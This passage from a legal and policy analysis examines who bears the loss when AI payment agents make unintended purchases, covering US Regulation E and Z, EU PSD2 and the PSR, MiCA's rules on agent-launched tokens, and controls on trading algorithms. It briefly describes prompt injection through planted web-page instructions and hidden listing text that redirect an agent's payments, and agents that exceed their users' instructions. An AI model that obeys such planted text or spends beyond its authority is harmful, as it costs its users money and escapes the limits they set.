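This classification affects how much a consumer can lose. *Agentic AI Payments* (2026), a white paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for retail banks, sets out the limits on a consumer's loss from unauthorised transfers. She loses at most $50 if she reports the transfer within two days of discovering it, and at most $500 if she reports it within 60 days. After that, there is no limit. The bank has to prove that she authorised the payment, but showing that she gave the agent access to her card may be enough.

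Opinions differ on how clear the law is for AI agents. The law firm Goodwin, in *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), calls the dispute between user and bank "largely settled" in the bank's favour. The Consumer Bankers Association considers the law uncertain and asks whether authorising an AI agent counts as handing over a card. Lande (2026), in *New Reg E Liability*, warns that AI could dramatically increase banks' liability.

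Regulation E's wording favours Goodwin's reading. It defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, so the photographer could argue that her agent is neither and that the exclusion for people she gave her card to doesn't apply. But an unauthorised transfer must also come from "a person other than the consumer". If the agent isn't a person, the photographer arguably made the transfer herself, using a tool. If the company behind the agent made it, she gave that company access, so the exclusion would probably apply. She probably loses either way, although Chargeflow, which sells software for handling card disputes, found no official rule or guidance on the point as of November 2026.

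She would be in a better position if she had already told her bank to stop accepting the agent's payments. Telling only the agent's developer wouldn't be enough.

A payment caused by prompt injection may not count as unauthorised. The CFPB treats a transfer as unauthorised when a thief obtained the consumer's card or login from her through fraud or robbery. An outsider who plants an instruction on a web page obtains neither, because the agent uses its existing access to pay him.

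Credit cards come under Regulation Z, which counts a payment as authorised if whoever made it had "actual, implied, or apparent authority". Goodwin thinks this arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But a cardholder can still dispute a purchase that she didn't accept or that the shop didn't deliver as agreed, and if she wins, the shop usually bears the loss. The photographer should therefore send the lens back rather than start using it.

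Businesses have less protection. State law lets a bank and a business customer agree on a security procedure for payment orders. Goodwin explains that if the procedure is commercially reasonable and the bank follows it in good faith, an order generally binds the customer even if nobody authorised it.

### The same purchase in Europe

EU law puts more weight on consent to the payment itself. Under the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), a payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it in a form agreed with her payment provider. Better Regulation's *Article 64 Consent and withdrawal of consent* shows that she can also consent to a series of payments. The provider normally has to refund an unauthorised payment. *Directive (EU) 2015/2366* (2015), the official text of PSD2, limits her share of the loss to €50 if someone misused her card, though she can lose more if she was grossly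 negligent. The UK kept the same basic test after leaving the EU and set its limit at £35.

So if the photographer and her bank had agreed that the agent could spend up to €1,500 per purchase, a €2,000 payment would be unauthorised. If she had given that limit only to the agent, the payment probably wouldn't count as unauthorised, because the bank had not agreed to the limit. If the limit had been €2,500, she would have consented to the payment even though the agent bought the wrong lens.

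European rules on strong customer authentication complicate payments by AI agents because they generally require the payer to prove her identity in two ways and to know the amount and the recipient. Solicitors Journal's *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, a British analysis, suggests that she could authenticate once and let the agent reuse the result, or add certain shops to a trusted list. It cautions that these arrangements would have to meet the requirements in substance, and notes that no UK guidance specifically covers liability for agents' payments.

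Consumers in the EU or UK may not need the payment rules, because they can usually cancel an online purchase of ordinary goods within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason. That would solve the photographer's problem, except perhaps for the cost of return postage. The right to cancel doesn't cover hotel bookings for fixed dates or most passenger tickets.

| How the agent paid | Who probably bears the loss if the shop offers no refund |
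|---|---|
| US debit card | The photographer |
| US debit card, after she told the bank to stop the agent's payments | The bank, apart from a small share if she reports the payment promptly |
| US credit card | The photographer, or the shop if she returns the lens and wins a dispute |
| Wire from a US business account | The business |
| EU or UK card, within limits agreed with the provider | The photographer, but she can usually make the shop take the lens back |
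| EU or UK card, outside those limits | The payment provider, apart from up to €50 or £35 |
| Stablecoins from her own wallet | The photographer |

The last row is less certain than it looks. The Consumer Bankers Association says it's unclear how far Regulation E applies to cryptocurrency. Freshfields notes that some stablecoin services in the EU may count as both crypto and payment services, so a company that handles the transfer might have duties under both sets of rules.

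The EU is replacing PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation. A Council of the EU draft, *Payment Services Regulation (PSR)* (2025), uses "permission" where PSD2 uses "consent", but authorisation still depends on it. According to The Paypers' *PSD3 and PSR clear ECON, fraud rules due from late 2028*, Parliament's final vote is due on 14 December 2026, and the main refund rules would apply from November 2028 at the earliest.

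Legal 500's *EU PSD3/PSR* (2026) explains that the new regulation will require payment providers to refund consumers manipulated by a fraudster posing as their provider. But if fraudsters send the fake message to the agent, they haven't manipulated the consumer. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary published on 2 December 2026 by the British security think tank RUSI, says regulation hasn't caught up with this kind of fraud.

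### Authorising an agent but not its purchase

The photographer authorised the agent to shop, and perhaps to spend up to $2,500, but she didn't authorise this lens. Under Regulation E, whether the purchase counts as authorised depends mostly on whether she gave the agent access. Under PSD2, it also depends on what she agreed with her bank about the payment. Neither test depends on whether she wanted the lens, even though the purchase is unintended because she didn't.

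The reason is that banks process payments without knowing what customers told their agents, and they would have trouble checking a customer's account of it later. A bank may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), which covers a discussion at a banking conference that November. Mondaq's *When The AI Purchase Goes Wrong, Who Pays* argues that many disputes will therefore depend on who can prove their version. A signed record naming the lens would help the photographer show what she wanted, but it wouldn't change the rule that makes her liable once the agent has her card.

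Customers would find it much harder to dispute an order they had approved themselves. *When AI Clicks "Pay"* (Earp-Thomas, 2026) says that shopping tools most commonly still ask for explicit approval before paying. The difficult cases come from products that buy automatically once certain conditions are met.

If the bank won't pay, the photographer can seek compensation from the company that runs the agent. Goodwin considers this the real legal risk, because existing law doesn't settle who pays when an agent exceeds its authority. She could claim that the company broke its contract, sold a defective product or misled her about what the agent could do. But participants at a Consumer Bankers Association symposium doubted that many people would bring such small claims. Legal fees could exceed $2,000, and online services often require arbitration and prohibit group lawsuits.

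The EU's new product liability directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It won't help a user whose AI agent buys the wrong thing, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data, but not the money wasted on the purchase.

### What automated traders already have to do

Stock markets have much stricter rules for software that can spend money. In the US, the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers that trade directly on an exchange or alternative trading system, or that give customers access to one. The SEC adopted it in 2010 and later found that Knight Capital had broken it.

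A broker's systems must reject an order before it reaches the market if the order would take the customer or the broker over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like duplicates or whose price or size is out of range. The broker has to keep these financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so it can't rely on checks in a customer's trading software. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply with the rule.

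The EU's equivalent, RTS 6, has applied since January 2018 to investment firms that use trading algorithms, and has more detailed requirements for testing and shutdown. Firms have to test algorithms away from the live market and, at least once a year, check that their systems can handle twice the busiest traffic of the previous six months. When a firm puts an algorithm into live use, it must limit what the algorithm can trade and how much. The firm also needs a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of its unfilled orders, and it has to know which algorithm and which trader or client each order came from.

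| Safeguard | US market access rule | EU RTS 6 | Typical agent wallet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits checked before each order | Required | Required | Often optional |
| Protection against repeated orders | Must block apparent duplicates | Must halt a strategy after a set number of repeats | Varies |
| Who controls the limits | The broker | The investment firm | Often the owner |
| Testing before use | No separate testing procedure | Required | Up to the developer |
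| Emergency stop | No specific kill switch | Must cancel unfilled orders | Varies |
| Real-time alerts | Prompt reports of completed trades | Within five seconds | Varies |

Most agent wallets fall outside both sets of rules. An agent that orders a lens, pays for data or launches a memecoin isn't trading shares on an exchange, and its owner is neither a broker nor an investment firm. If an agent does trade shares through a US broker, the broker's controls apply to its orders, but they mainly protect the broker and the market. They would probably let through an order for $2,000 of the wrong company's shares if the customer had the money.

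Regulators could still apply the principle of outside control to wallets by requiring wallet companies to set a total limit that neither the agent nor its copies could change. This would be harder for wallets that people run themselves, because no company stands between the agent and the network.

### Who issued a token that nobody planned?

The tokens launched through Grok and Bankrbot raise a different legal question because the EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation (MiCA) puts duties on people and organisations that issue or offer tokens. Anyone offering an ordinary token to the public generally has to be a legal entity and publish a white paper describing the token and its risks. Exemptions include offers worth no more than €1 million over 12 months.

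MiCA defines an issuer as a person or undertaking that issues crypto-assets, and its introductory text adds that issuers control the creation of the asset. Grok can't be an issuer because it is software. xAI is a weak candidate, since it apparently neither chose to create a token nor controlled the launch. The user who set up the launch and the companies whose software carried it out are stronger candidates. The launch records list Grok's wallet as the creator's, which shows who would receive the fees but doesn't establish who controlled the launch.

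The offeror may be someone else. MiCA defines an offer broadly, as a communication that gives people enough information about the token and the terms to decide whether to buy. Bankrbot's launch post might qualify if it gave the terms. Grok's later posts promoting DRB are a greater risk for xAI than Grok's suggestion of the name, because they came from xAI's own account after the token was on sale. However, MiCA's introductory text says that tokens with no identifiable issuer should fall outside these duties, so everyone involved has a reason to deny being the issuer.

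US federal securities laws apply to a token's issuer only if the token is a security. On 27 February 2025, eight days before the DRB launch, SEC staff published their view that typical memecoins are not securities and that those laws don't protect buyers. The statement has no legal force, and the staff said other federal and state laws could still apply to fraud. On the staff's view, nobody had to register DRB with the SEC, whoever issued it.

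Issuing a stablecoin generally requires authorisation under MiCA. The US GENIUS Act, signed in July 2025, will allow only approved companies to issue payment stablecoins in the US once it takes effect, in January 2027 at the latest. If an agent launched a dollar-backed coin for its owner, the owner could be breaking the law even if nobody lost money.

### Rules, guidance and private terms

The binding payment rules described above predate AI shopping agents. In January 2026 the Consumer Bankers Association reported that federal regulators had issued no guidance specific to payments by AI agents, and it expected no quick changes to the law. It suggested that the industry write its own rules.

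Officials have mostly said that existing law is enough for now. According to Chargeflow, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson said on 25 September 2026 that this wasn't the time for new laws on AI agents. He also warned companies against using agents to avoid blame. In Britain, the Bank of England's financial policy committee called existing regulation flexible and didn't ask for new legislation, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Know Your Agent* (2026). Neither statement creates a duty or gives the photographer a right to a refund. The Financial Stability Board's practices for AI in finance are voluntary.

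Card networks have gone further, through contracts. Goodwin reports that Visa and Mastercard issued rules or guidance on agents in the months before June 2026. Visa requires companies that offer agent payments to register, verify the user's instructions, enforce limits that match those instructions and keep records. Visa can fine a company that breaks these terms. The terms don't guarantee customers a refund, though they leave customers free to sue even a company that complies.

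FBT Gibbons' *The Payment Infrastructure Layer* describes network rules and Google's mandates as private choices that will determine how disputes work long before courts or legislatures settle the law. Private terms can change faster than a statute, and the companies that write them have an interest in the outcome. Worldpay's *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* describes Visa's Intelligent Commerce Connect, launched in April 2026 and still in a pilot, which lets approved agents pay at shops that already accept Visa.

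Some companies also voluntarily promise to protect customers from losses. The major card networks waive cardholders' liability for unauthorised payments, but that doesn't help if the agent's purchase counts as authorised. American Express launched Agent Purchase Protection in April 2026, according to the website State of AI. A promise like this could cover the photographer where the law does not, depending on its terms.

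### Who should pay?

In *Disputes and friendly fraud in agentic commerce*, Greenwood finds arguments for holding the consumer, the agent or the merchant responsible, and notes that no ruling has settled the matter. Whoever is held responsible would have a reason to prevent mistakes, but would not always be able to.

Making users pay encourages them to give clear instructions and set low limits. It also discourages false claims by people who regret a purchase and blame the agent, a form of what the industry calls friendly fraud. But the photographer can't inspect the model or fix its confirmation step. People may also avoid agents if one mistake can cost them $2,000. The Consumer Bankers Association credits the 1978 law behind Regulation E, which limited consumers' losses, with giving people the confidence to use electronic payments.

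The developer can fix the agent, and has more reason to do so if it pays for the agent's mistakes. Suppose one purchase in 1,000 goes wrong and each mistake costs $2,000, an average of $2 per purchase. A better confirmation step costs the developer 50 cents per purchase and prevents half the mistakes, saving $1. Adding the step saves the developer a net 50 cents per purchase if it pays for mistakes, but if users pay, the developer spends 50 cents and gains nothing unless customers notice the difference. However, a developer liable for every unwanted purchase would also pay for dishonest claims and for purchases caused by vague instructions, and would pass the cost on to careful users.

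Banks and wallet companies can enforce limits and spot repeated payments, so it makes sense for them to cover the loss when they let through a payment that broke a limit they had agreed to enforce. But they can't tell whether an agent bought the right item. If they had to refund every wrong item, their safest response would be to block agents, and Goodwin notes that banks may already restrict the use of their cards with agents. MiCA makes companies that hold customers' crypto liable for losses from incidents attributable to them, such as a hack they failed to prevent. That liability probably doesn't cover a transfer that the customer's own agent requested.

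A shop can offer returns and describe its products accurately. It should pay if hidden text in its listing manipulated the agent, but it has done nothing wrong by delivering the lens the agent ordered. If shops had to pay for every such mistake, they would probably raise prices or turn agents away, as some online platforms already do, according to Solicitors Journal. Greenwood wants regulation to list the checks a shop must make to avoid liability, which would at least tell shops when they can safely accept an order.

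The developer is the strongest candidate to bear the loss for the wrong lens, provided that the photographer's instructions were clear and a record of them survives. A rule making the developer liable could still leave her with the first $50, as Regulation E does for unauthorised payments she reports promptly, so that she has a reason to be careful. The rule would be harder to apply to software such as OpenClaw, where the owner may choose the model and write the instructions. Nik Pash built Lobstar Wilde himself, so he would have had no one else to claim against under this rule.
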